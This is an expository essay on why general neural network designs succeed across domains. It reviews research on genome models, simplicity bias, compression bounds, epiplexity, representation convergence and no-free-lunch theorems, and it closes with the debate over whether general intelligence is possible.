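The network with the most pretraining data did worst of these six. Its data came from many human genomes, which are nearly identical to each other, and near-copies had also made training data less useful for protein models. Much of the tuned network's lead came from one group of tasks, on chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA. Still, its results show that the 18 tasks contain patterns that a network can learn from labels alone, and pretraining had failed to capture enough of them.

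Results for satellite images were closer. In 2024, the best pretrained network was already slightly ahead, averaging 78.80 on nine classification tasks, compared with 77.85 for the tuned network and 73.97 for an ordinary Wide ResNet. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 76.69, so some knowledge of everyday pictures probably carries over to satellite images.

The Wide ResNet, one of the tuned baselines, was developed for photographs, but with new filter sizes it beat networks built and pretrained for DNA. This reuse of an architecture across domains counts against the strong reading of the specialisation claim. Large-scale pretraining within the domain did badly.

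Tailoring improved the DNA score from 0.694 to 0.761. When Xu and colleagues repeated the filter search 15 times on each of three DNA tasks, the filters it found were similar within a task but differed between tasks. A program chose the filters, so this counts as one learner if the search is part of the learner, and as many if it is not. Even with the search included, the method was uncompetitive at forecasting, so the team used autoregression there.

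Genome models have since grown much larger. Evo 2, announced in February 2025, has up to 40 billion weights. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, its training data contain more than 9.3 trillion DNA letters from over 128,000 genomes. These genomes come from all domains of life, so they are far more varied than human genomes alone. The data also include DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which makes up about 98% of the human genome and which protein models aren't trained on.

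Evo 2 learns by next-token prediction, like a text model, but it isn't a plain transformer. As *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* explains, its architecture, StripedHyena2, combines attention with convolution so that it can process sequences of up to a million letters. Full attention over a sequence that long would need about a trillion comparisons per step, and convolution needs far less computation. The design therefore adapts to the data, but mainly to their length, and neither attention nor convolution is specific to biology.

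In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the two largest DNA networks, with 2.5 billion weights each, both scored lower than Caduceus-PH, which has 1.9 million. We therefore can't infer from Evo 2's size alone whether it closes the gap they found. To find out, we would need to compare it with a small convolutional network, tuned with equal care, on the same tasks.

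## Whether shared simplicity explains the successes

One general design works well on text, images, proteins and games, and has closed much of the gap on tables and time series. Goldblum and colleagues explain this by noting that real data from very different domains have much lower Kolmogorov complexity than random data, and that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that among functions that fit the data, they prefer those with short descriptions. If so, the same bias could suit almost every domain.

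Experiments give some support to both halves of this explanation. Its weak point is the inference from low complexity to successful learning, because some data with very short descriptions are impossible to learn in practice.

### How a classifier compresses labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 10,000 medical scans, half of which show a tumour, but only the sender knows which ones. Sending the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. The sender could instead do the following:

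1. Send a trained classifier. Suppose its description takes 3,000 bits.
2. Encode the labels by arithmetic coding, using the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 90%, each label costs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and all of them together cost about 1,500 bits.

The total is about 4,500 bits, so a good classifier proves that the labels have low complexity, given the scans. The cost of sending the classifier is also fixed, so it matters less as the number of labels grows. For n labels, Goldblum and colleagues show that the complexity per label is at most

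CE/ln 2 + (K + 2 log₂ K + c)/n

CE is the cross-entropy, the error measure that classifiers usually minimise in training. Dividing it by ln 2 gives the average number of bits needed to encode a label. K is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

In one study, small networks compressed the labels of real tabular datasets, and convolutional networks compressed those of two collections of small photographs. In most cases, sending the compressed labels, the network and the decompression code took far fewer bits in total than sending the labels directly.

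The inputs are compressible too. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. The same program reduced a shuffled copy to 837 megabytes, so much of the original reduction came from the order of the text and not just from an inefficient file format.

The inequality also leads to a new no-free-lunch theorem. Almost no random string has a short description, so almost no random labelling can have a small classifier that predicts it well. For n uniformly random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier has

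CE ≥ ln C − (ln 2/n)(K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)

Guessing uniformly among C classes gives a cross-entropy of ln C. For a million yes-or-no labels and a classifier of 10,000 bits, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 0.99 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which averages over labellings, this one holds for nearly every individual labelling and for all classifiers at once, including any chosen after seeing all the labels. To do much better than guessing, a classifier must be large enough to store the labels.

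### An image network that reads tables

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a specialised network has a more general bias by turning rows of tables into pictures and training a small convolutional network to classify them. Each pixel held one feature, such as a number from an airline flight record, or a zero if it was unused. The network's filters are designed for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of these pictures.

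The network still predicted well, and the team used a mathematical bound to find out how much of this simplicity could explain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most the error rate on the training data plus

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where K is the length of the classifier's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a classifier of 8,000 bits and 99% confidence, the extra term is 17 percentage points with 100,000 examples and 5 points with a million. A simple classifier that fits many examples is therefore very unlikely to have done so by luck.

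On these tables, the bound came close to the actual test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the network's success outside its own domain. However, they imposed some of the simplicity themselves, by letting the weights move in only 250 to 2,000 random directions and then rounding them. The experiment therefore shows that an image network can represent simple, accurate rules for tables and that restricted training finds them, but not that ordinary training would find equally simple ones. It also didn't compare the network with decision trees, so it isn't evidence against the advantage that trees had on tables at the time.

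### Language models and simple sequences

Goldblum and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-3 on number sequences built from the position i, the number 2, and the operations of addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially as this length increased. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

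This preference for simplicity is real, but it may come from GPT-3's training text, which presumably included many simple number sequences. To test for the preference without training, the team had GPT-2 networks with random weights generate strings of ten bits. Here they measured complexity by the length of the shortest piece that produces the string when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained networks produced the most repetitive strings more often than chance would, so they could also predict the next bit of a simple string better than chance.

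A test with strings of 100 bits shows how small this initial bias is.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bits | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With 100,000 strings from each source, the difference between untrained networks and random bits is statistically clear, but it is only about 1% of the difference that training makes. The test may understate the simplicity bias, because drawing each bit at random from the network's predictions adds noise. Still, most of the simplicity bias in these language models seems to come from training on text.

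### Choosing among 100 million models

The obvious risk in letting a program choose its own model is that, among very many candidates, some will do well on the validation data by luck. Goldblum and colleagues apply their bound to 100 million models and 20,000 validation examples. The largest likely gap between validation error and true error is

√((ln 100,000,000 + ln 100)/(2 × 20,000))

with 99% confidence. They report a gap of less than 3.4%, but the formula gives 2.4%. Leaving out the factor of 2 gives 3.4%. Either way, the gap is small, and it grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With 10^16 models it would be 3.2%.

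The bound guarantees that the winner's validation score is close to its true performance, but not that this performance is good. If the labels were uniformly random, all 100 million models would have a true error rate near 50%, and the winner's validation error would also be near 50%. Automatic selection therefore succeeds only if at least one candidate has a suitable bias.

In a related experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined a small convolutional network with a larger Vision Transformer and penalized reliance on the larger one. The combination matched the better of the two on a small image collection (93.9%) and a large one (81.1%), although on a third it scored 72.0%, compared with 75.2% for the small network alone. One learner can thus handle different amounts of data fairly well, but the experiment used only photographs.

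### Which parts of a network produce the bias

The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a learner that picked at random among those that fit its training data would almost always pick a complex one and do no better than guessing on new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that networks learning rules about strings of bits avoid this through a bias towards simple functions that exactly offsets the growth in number. If one level of complexity has 1,000 times as many functions as another, each of its functions is about 1,000 times less likely.

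Mingard and colleagues treated this bias as a property of the architecture. They combined it with a measure of how well functions fit the data and accurately predicted which functions networks learned in ordinary training.

Not all neural networks have this bias, though. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. The complexity depended heavily on the activation function, a fixed rule that a network applies to the numbers inside each layer. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

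| Leads to simpler functions | Makes no difference | Leads to more complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width of the layers | Other activation functions, such as sine waves |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer | | Multiplying internal numbers together, as attention does |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | | More layers |
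| Small weights | | Large weights |

The functions of ReLU networks stayed simple even with many layers or large weights. Transformers with random weights also tended to produce simple sequences, though the strength of this tendency depended on their components. Teney and colleagues built one network with no bias toward slow or rapid variation. Its functions looked like white noise, and it could be trained but was useless in practice.

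Transformers and modern convolutional networks share most of the components in the left-hand column. This may be why they perform about equally well on images and proteins. But engineers kept these components because they worked on popular problems, so a supposedly general network's bias may already be tailored to those problems.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by searching for the best activation function for each dataset. On four standard image classification datasets, the search improved accuracy very little. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU.

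The outcome changed when the team used the same images but asked for a number instead of a category, such as the quantity 7 for a picture of a seven. Irregular activation functions then worked clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The best bias therefore depends on the form of the task as well as the kind of data.

On 16 tables from the Grinsztajn et al. benchmark, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activation functions removed the gap, and learning a separate function for each column sometimes let the network outperform the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables. These results fit the earlier finding that tables contain abrupt jumps that networks miss. The networks were small and plain, so large transformers may behave differently, but the usual simplicity bias suits images better than tables.

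### Short programs that look random

The theorem of Goldblum and colleagues rules out learning when the labels have no short description, but a short description doesn't guarantee that the labels can be learned. For example, a short program and key can generate a cipher's output, which is designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the key.

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can recover it. Suppose a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a 256-bit key, and labels each number with one bit of its encrypted result. The cipher's code and the key fit in a few kilobytes, so even a billion of these labels have very low Kolmogorov complexity. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible learner can predict the next label noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

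A learner with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 keys, about 10^77, and keep one that fits. Solomonoff induction would also learn the labels eventually, because it considers every program. A real transformer would score about 50%, as it would on truly random labels.

Such data are common. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that JAX, a software library for machine learning, generates its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on. So "random" labels that researchers generate this way also have low Kolmogorov complexity. The argument assumes that secure ciphers exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

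Low complexity is therefore too broad a property to explain why neural networks succeed. The explanation has to rest on a narrower property that real data have and cipher output lacks.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

Finzi and colleagues propose such a property, which they call epiplexity. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a fixed time limit, and choose the program P that minimises

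length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every bit is 50:50") does as well as possible. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random number generator looks like coin tosses to any learner with a realistic time limit.

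One experimental test used cellular automata with a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so any rule can be written in eight bits. Transformers received a random starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

| Rule | What happened in training | Learnable structure | Apparent randomness |
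|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The error quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Slow improvement that continued with more computing power | High | Medium |

All three rules have descriptions of the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity can't explain the differences. A transformer learned Rule 30 well enough to predict its result after eight steps, but working backwards from the result to the starting row was much harder.

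Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide. A network that can't carry out all 48 steps can still learn which patterns occur and what happens when they meet. This knowledge takes more space than the eight-bit rule. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that wrote out the intermediate steps suddenly did better once they had enough computing power, probably because they had found the short, exact method. A learner with limited time may therefore succeed by learning many useful regularities without finding the simplest description, so its success need not come from a direct preference for short programs.

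Epiplexity can only be estimated, since nobody can search all programs. One rough estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and its final error. This area is small for noise, because the error never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the error falls at once.

With a more rigorous method and equal computing budgets, Finzi and colleagues found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random to the networks, mostly because exact pixel values are unpredictable. Estimates for much larger datasets also put text first and images last. Finzi and colleagues offer this ranking as a reason that pretraining on text helps in more domains than pretraining on images.

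They also trained transformers on chess games written in two orders. In one, the final position came before the moves, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. This order had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on it solved puzzles about as well as those trained on the other order and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

Epiplexity is a better candidate than low complexity for what makes data learnable, but it measures only how much structure the data has. Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular new task. Two domains could both have a lot of structure but share none of it, in which case a learner might need a different bias for each.

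### Whether text and image networks converge

One way to look for common structure is to compare what networks learn in different domains. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. They tested this with vision networks and language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions:

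1. Run each image through the vision network, and find the ten other images with the most similar internal numbers.
2. Run its caption through the language model, and find the ten most similar captions.
3. Count how many of the ten images and ten captions belong to the same pairs. Two matches give a score of 0.2.
4. Average over all the pairs.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision networks. Huh and colleagues suggest simplicity bias as one cause, because a shared bias toward the simplest solution narrows the range of solutions that networks reach. They also suggest that the bias gets stronger as networks grow. However, Teney and colleagues found that width made no difference to complexity in untrained networks, so any strengthening of the bias with width would have to come from training.

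The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, although chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They also accept that systems for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein structure or keeping a car in its lane, might have little in common.

Later tests have weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wide layers produce more accidental similarity. Deep networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the most similar pair.

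To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above the level found with shuffled captions. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

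Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, show that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so they searched for neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions instead. The score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above chance. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between text and images stayed stable. The networks therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

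More detailed captions increased language models' agreement with vision networks only up to about 100 to 250 words. The link between this agreement and language ability also weakened in newer models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study agreed with vision networks less than the earlier trend predicted, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

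Other critics question what such scores measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may reflect accidental correlations rather than a shared reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two networks share depends on how similarity is defined, and that the training procedure and objective determine which definitions they reliably meet.

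Even strong agreement between text and image networks would only weakly support the simplicity explanation. Captions describe their images, so the two networks learn about many of the same things. The measure also needs matched pairs, and there is no natural way to pair a protein with a chess position. The transfer from brackets and cellular automata to English is more direct evidence that very different domains share abstract structure.

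## Objections to the explanation from simplicity

Explaining cross-domain success by simplicity requires a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on who applies it. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how much that choice can matter.

### Two rules that fit the same points

A learner has to find a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. All arithmetic is modulo 19, so only the remainder after division by 19 is kept. In the training data, the rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and the learner must predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers.

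Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits modulo 19. At x = 4 it gives −15, which equals 4 modulo 19, and it leaves 8 and 11 unchanged. At x = 0 it gives 9.

Size alone is not always enough to choose between two families of rules. The usual advice is to choose from a small family, because a large one will contain a rule that fits by luck. That advice favors the 361 rules of the form ax + b over the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

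Description length measures simplicity only relative to a chosen language. A programming language could have a one-letter command for a particular cubic function and need a long program to return a number unchanged. Every learner has a simplicity bias in some language, because a language can be designed to give the shortest codes to the functions that learner favours.

The standard reply is that switching languages changes complexity by only a bounded amount. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this depends on choosing the languages before the sequence. For any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. But if we fix the sequence first, we can find two languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

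The experiments on simplicity bias are still informative. Mingard and colleagues, for instance, measured complexity with a standard compression algorithm rather than a language invented to fit the results. Sterkenburg accepts that a match between networks' bias, such an algorithm's measure of complexity and real data may be significant. But he sees it as the discovery of one particular bias, which leaves open where that bias is appropriate.

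### Favouring what is accessible

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with a bias towards methods that are accessible from the information one already has. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instructions for obtaining something. For example, the instructions for producing *Hamlet* without any background information must contain a compressed copy of the play, but a short download command is enough with internet access.

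This gives a reason to prefer one rule over the other. A program that chooses f(x) = x after seeing only the first point is easy to write, but a program could single out the cubic before seeing all three points only if its programmer built in equivalent information.

The formal version is Solomonoff induction with access to the background information. It combines the predictions of all programs, giving a 1,000-bit program a weight of roughly 2^−1000. Over any sequence, the total prediction error of Solomonoff induction is therefore at most about 1,000 bits more than that program's, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

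Regret is the extra error a predictor makes compared with a rival. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a fixed constant, the ideal predictor's regret is at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background information. The bound holds for every data sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. A program that stores next year's football results can beat the ideal predictor by a wide margin, but only because someone supplied those results. A rival with a very long but irrelevant random seed gains almost nothing from it.

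The guarantee only compares the ideal predictor with its rivals. In a uniformly random world, neither it nor any realistic rival would do better than guessing. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure it will predict accurately. They therefore give a reason to adopt a bias toward simplicity, but they don't explain why that bias succeeds on photographs or proteins.

An earlier theorem also shows how little a general preference for simplicity guarantees. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) assumed that simple labellings are more probable, with the probabilities that Solomonoff induction uses. They proved that some learner then has an average error below 50% if there are enough inputs and it sees the labels of all but a fixed number of them. They call this result "extremely weak". The learner in the proof guesses 1 for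 the remaining inputs if every label so far has been 1. Its whole advantage comes from one function, "always 1", which keeps a fixed share of the probability however many inputs there are.

### An ideal that no computer can run

The ideal predictor is incomputable, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce more output. Faster computers won't solve this problem. Sterkenburg presents an argument, first made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, that defeats any predictor a computer can run:

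1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Write down whichever bit it considers less likely.
3. Add this bit to the sequence and repeat.

For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. If the predictor gives 1 a probability of 70%, for example, the next bit is 0. The predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance, yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the whole sequence, so another program could predict every bit. A version of the no-free-lunch result therefore holds even if every sequence follows a computable rule, and a predictor still needs a narrower bias than the assumption that data are patterned.

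Ebtekar and colleagues treat the ideal as a limit that real systems can approach, and cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly do so. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal, given a suitable choice of language and cut-offs. Every such approximation lacks universality, the property that made the ideal attractive.

Accessibility partly resolves this, since the available information limits the choice of language. It does not account for limited computing time, which Ebtekar and colleagues leave out of their analysis. This omission matters a lot for cross-domain success, as the cipher example shows.

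It is also unsettled whether networks favour short programs in general. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network resembles a short program but is not the same thing.

### Past success as evidence

Goldblum and colleagues support their case with the success of networks on many real datasets. Ebtekar and colleagues object that their no-free-lunch theorem for learning from earlier tasks also applies to this kind of evidence. Suppose there are N tasks, each of which assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs. After a learner has seen m complete tasks, the remaining tasks can be labelled in k^((N−m)n) ways, and each of the k^n possible labellings of the next task occurs in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

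There are 256 possible binary labellings of three-bit inputs. If the first nine of ten tasks all require copying the first bit, the tenth could still be any of the 256. Counting these possibilities gives no reason to expect that the tenth task will also require copying the first bit. The same is true if the earlier tasks involve text, code, images and proteins and the next involves a kind of data nobody has tried.

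This theorem is as secure as the original, but it counts equally against every inference from experience, including the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume argued that logic can't show that the future will resemble the past, and that appealing to experience assumes what it is supposed to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that justifying a learning algorithm's predictions reduces to Hume's original problem, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen.

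The objection also concerns justification more than explanation. If nine tasks required copying the first bit, that explains why a single-bit learner succeeded on them, whatever the tenth task requires. Shared structure could explain the successes so far in the same way. The theorem rules out proving, from past results alone, that the next domain will share that structure.

### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

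Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a more modest kind of justification. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error: every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A user can supply an assumption suited to the problem, and learning theory can then show that a method does well if that assumption is right.

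Suppose the user assumes that a certain set of F classifiers contains a good one. A standard method picks the one with the fewest errors on n training examples. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as the future cases, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in the set by at most

√(ln F/(2n))

With a million classifiers and 10,000 training examples, picking the classifier with the fewest training errors gives an expected error at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best classifier. If the best classifier has an error rate of 5%, the method's expected error is at most 7.6%. Picking the classifier with the most training errors gives an expected error within 2.6 points of the worst classifier's. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee of coming close to the best of the methods it compares, while anti-cross-validation, which picks the method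 with the highest validation error, comes close to the worst.

This is consistent with Wolpert's result that the two are equal on average. With very many inputs and uniformly random labels, nearly every classifier has an error rate close to 50%, so the best and worst in the set are almost equally accurate.

The guarantee doesn't show that the set contains a good classifier. Defending the assumption that it does requires another inference with its own assumptions, and this soon leads outside machine learning. In deep learning, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, it is also hard to separate the general method from the user's assumption. ARIMA comes with an explicit set of candidate rules, and TabPFN's designers wrote down how they generated its training tables. But for a large language model, the corresponding assumptions are spread over the architecture, the training method and the data,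 and nobody has stated them in full.

### What the word "simple" explains

Even an agreed measure of simplicity would not explain why simple functions should predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that recent accounts of deep learning do not explain this either.

Classical learning theory does link a kind of simplicity to success, but it is the simplicity of a whole family of functions. If the family is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, performance on the training examples is a good guide to performance on new ones, however complicated the individual functions are. In the modulo-19 example, the guarantee is the same for the 361 cubics as for the 361 rules of the form ax + b. Conversely, the family sin(αx) has only one adjustable number but is flexible enough to separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible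 way.

Neural networks fall outside this theory. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit training pictures with random labels almost perfectly, though they then fail on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks do well on both training and new pictures. These networks can therefore represent a very wide range of functions, and the usual explanation for their success on new pictures is that training picks a simple function from the many that fit.

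Classical theory links the simplicity of a family of functions to good prediction, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that does this for the simplicity of an individual function. In their view, the word "simple" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of good method. Calling the property "low norm" (roughly, small weights) would make the gap more obvious, because nobody thinks small weights are a general guide to the truth.

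When a network has found a short classifier that fits the data, the compression bound used by Goldblum and colleagues explains why the classifier keeps working on new examples from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues respond, correctly, that bounds of this type are informative only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language. The bound therefore doesn't explain why such classifiers exist for so many kinds of real data, but this is a smaller gap than their main argument suggests.

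### Where the simplicity could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible answers without endorsing any. The boldest is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim hard to believe. They also point out that if we infer that the world is simple from the success of machine learning, we can't then use its simplicity to explain that success. Simple laws wouldn't be enough to explain it, since the cipher also follows a short rule.

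Another answer is that people make data simple by how they define categories, take measurements and assemble datasets. They need not put in patterns by hand, since an image network still receives plain colour values. The protein experiments provide some evidence for this, because thinning out closely related proteins in the training data made contact predictions more accurate. But people did not design the proteins, and Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about internet text, which developers mostly take as they find it.

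The remaining option is to look for assumptions that hold in particular domains instead of a universal explanation. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) does this for images. It starts from photographs that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, which is like zooming out, left the shape of the contrast distribution unchanged. Converting the pictures to pure black and white changed the exponent that describes the pattern only from 0.19 to 0.20.

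Ruderman explained this with a simple model in which cardboard shapes of many sizes, each a single shade of grey, fall onto a floor and overlap. Brightness is constant inside a shape and changes abruptly at its edge. With the right spread of sizes, the mixture of smooth areas and edges looks the same at every level of zoom.

Batterman and Woodward conjecture that networks do well on images because standard training favours low-norm functions, which mostly change gradually. They expect networks to do worse on data without this smoothness, which is consistent with older results on tables with abrupt jumps. However, smoothness in images is only loosely related to smoothness in classifiers. In a smooth picture, brightness changes little between neighbouring pixels, whereas a smooth classifier's output changes little between similar pictures.

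There is a good argument that the data matter in some way. A network has the same built-in preferences whether its training labels are true or random, but it generalises only from the true ones, so the preferences alone can't explain the difference.

Local assumptions are the best supported of these answers, but they lose much of the appeal of simplicity as a single explanation for all domains. Gradual changes in brightness across an image do not explain why a model succeeds with amino acids or chess moves. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same scaling pattern occurs in other domains. If it does not, one design may succeed across domains because its bias is broad enough to suit several different regularities, rather than because all the data share one property.

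### The tasks people choose to study

Any argument from a list of successful domains also depends on how the domains were chosen. Lattimore and Hutter argue for a universal bias that succeeds in "all interesting problem domains", and exclude random problems as no more interesting than predicting coin flips. Excluding them is sensible, but it makes the claim partly true by definition.

Batterman and Woodward note that an image without the usual structure would look like noise to us, so people would be unlikely to sort such images into categories. The pictures people do collect are also mostly unambiguous. Few are halfway between a cat and a dog, which makes them easier to classify.

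How much this selection matters depends on which tasks are missing. Suppose there were 1,000 possible prediction tasks, with these invented results:

| Which methods predict well? | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither a general network nor a specialised method | 850 |
| Both | 100 |
| Only a specialised method | 40 |
| Only a general network | 10 |

The general network succeeds on 11% of all the tasks. If researchers study only tasks on which some method works, its success rate is 73%, compared with 93% for specialised methods. If they publish only the general network's successes, it appears to work every time.

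Leaving out the 850 hopeless tasks does little harm to a test of the specialisation claim, because tailored learners fail on them too, but leaving out the 40 would hide the cases that support the claim. Researchers do publish some such cases, including results on tables, forecasting and genomes. Biologists also wanted to predict protein structures long before transformers existed, so they can't have chosen the problem to suit transformers. But abandoned attempts are hard to count, and engineers have spent years keeping the designs that worked on popular benchmarks.

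People look for problems with patterns in them, which weakens the argument that success on benchmarks shows the world is simple. This selection also undermines any estimate of how many domains a general network can handle, and any confident forecast about an untried domain.

Selective publication does much less to weaken the case against the strong reading of the specialisation claim. A real success in a new domain counts against that reading regardless of why researchers tried the domain. Comparisons within one task, such as pretrained against random weights, are also fairly safe because both networks face the same data, but selective publication can still exaggerate the average gain.

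Selection also could not have produced the successes by itself. In the invented example of the medical scans, a classifier saved about 5,500 bits. At most about one in 10^1655 of all possible labellings can be compressed that far. People could never have found such a task by searching random labellings, so the structure must come from the scans and the disease, or from how doctors classify them.

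## What the evidence means for the claim that general intelligence is impossible

Some AI researchers use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. AGI usually means AI that can match people at all intellectual work, although much of the dispute is about its definition. The argument also comes up in debates about safety, because an AI that can't be general may seem less dangerous.

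### Richards on the tasks people want done

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and machine learning at McGill University, gave a careful version of the argument in a 2022 podcast interview about the risk of AI wiping out humanity. He argued that because no learning algorithm outperforms all others on all tasks, every algorithm is either good at some things and bad at others or mediocre at everything, so an AI that is good at literally anything cannot exist.

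He added that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people want done, he said, "we don't have a mathematical proof", so he relied on intuition. Designers have to choose which tasks a system should do well, and he thought AI could be as general as a human being, perhaps somewhat more so. But he did not expect one system to predict protein folding, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit.

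He also had some experimental evidence. Language models transferred well to related tasks, but nobody had convincingly shown transfer to arbitrary ones. He read the Gato results as favouring training within a domain, but those results are mixed, since pretraining on all the data worked best for two of the four new tasks.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then leaving Meta, went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying, "There is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). In his view, the term refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. His example was chess, which people play worse than machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

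Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem means any finite system must, in practice, specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a suitable one can run any program. On chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game.

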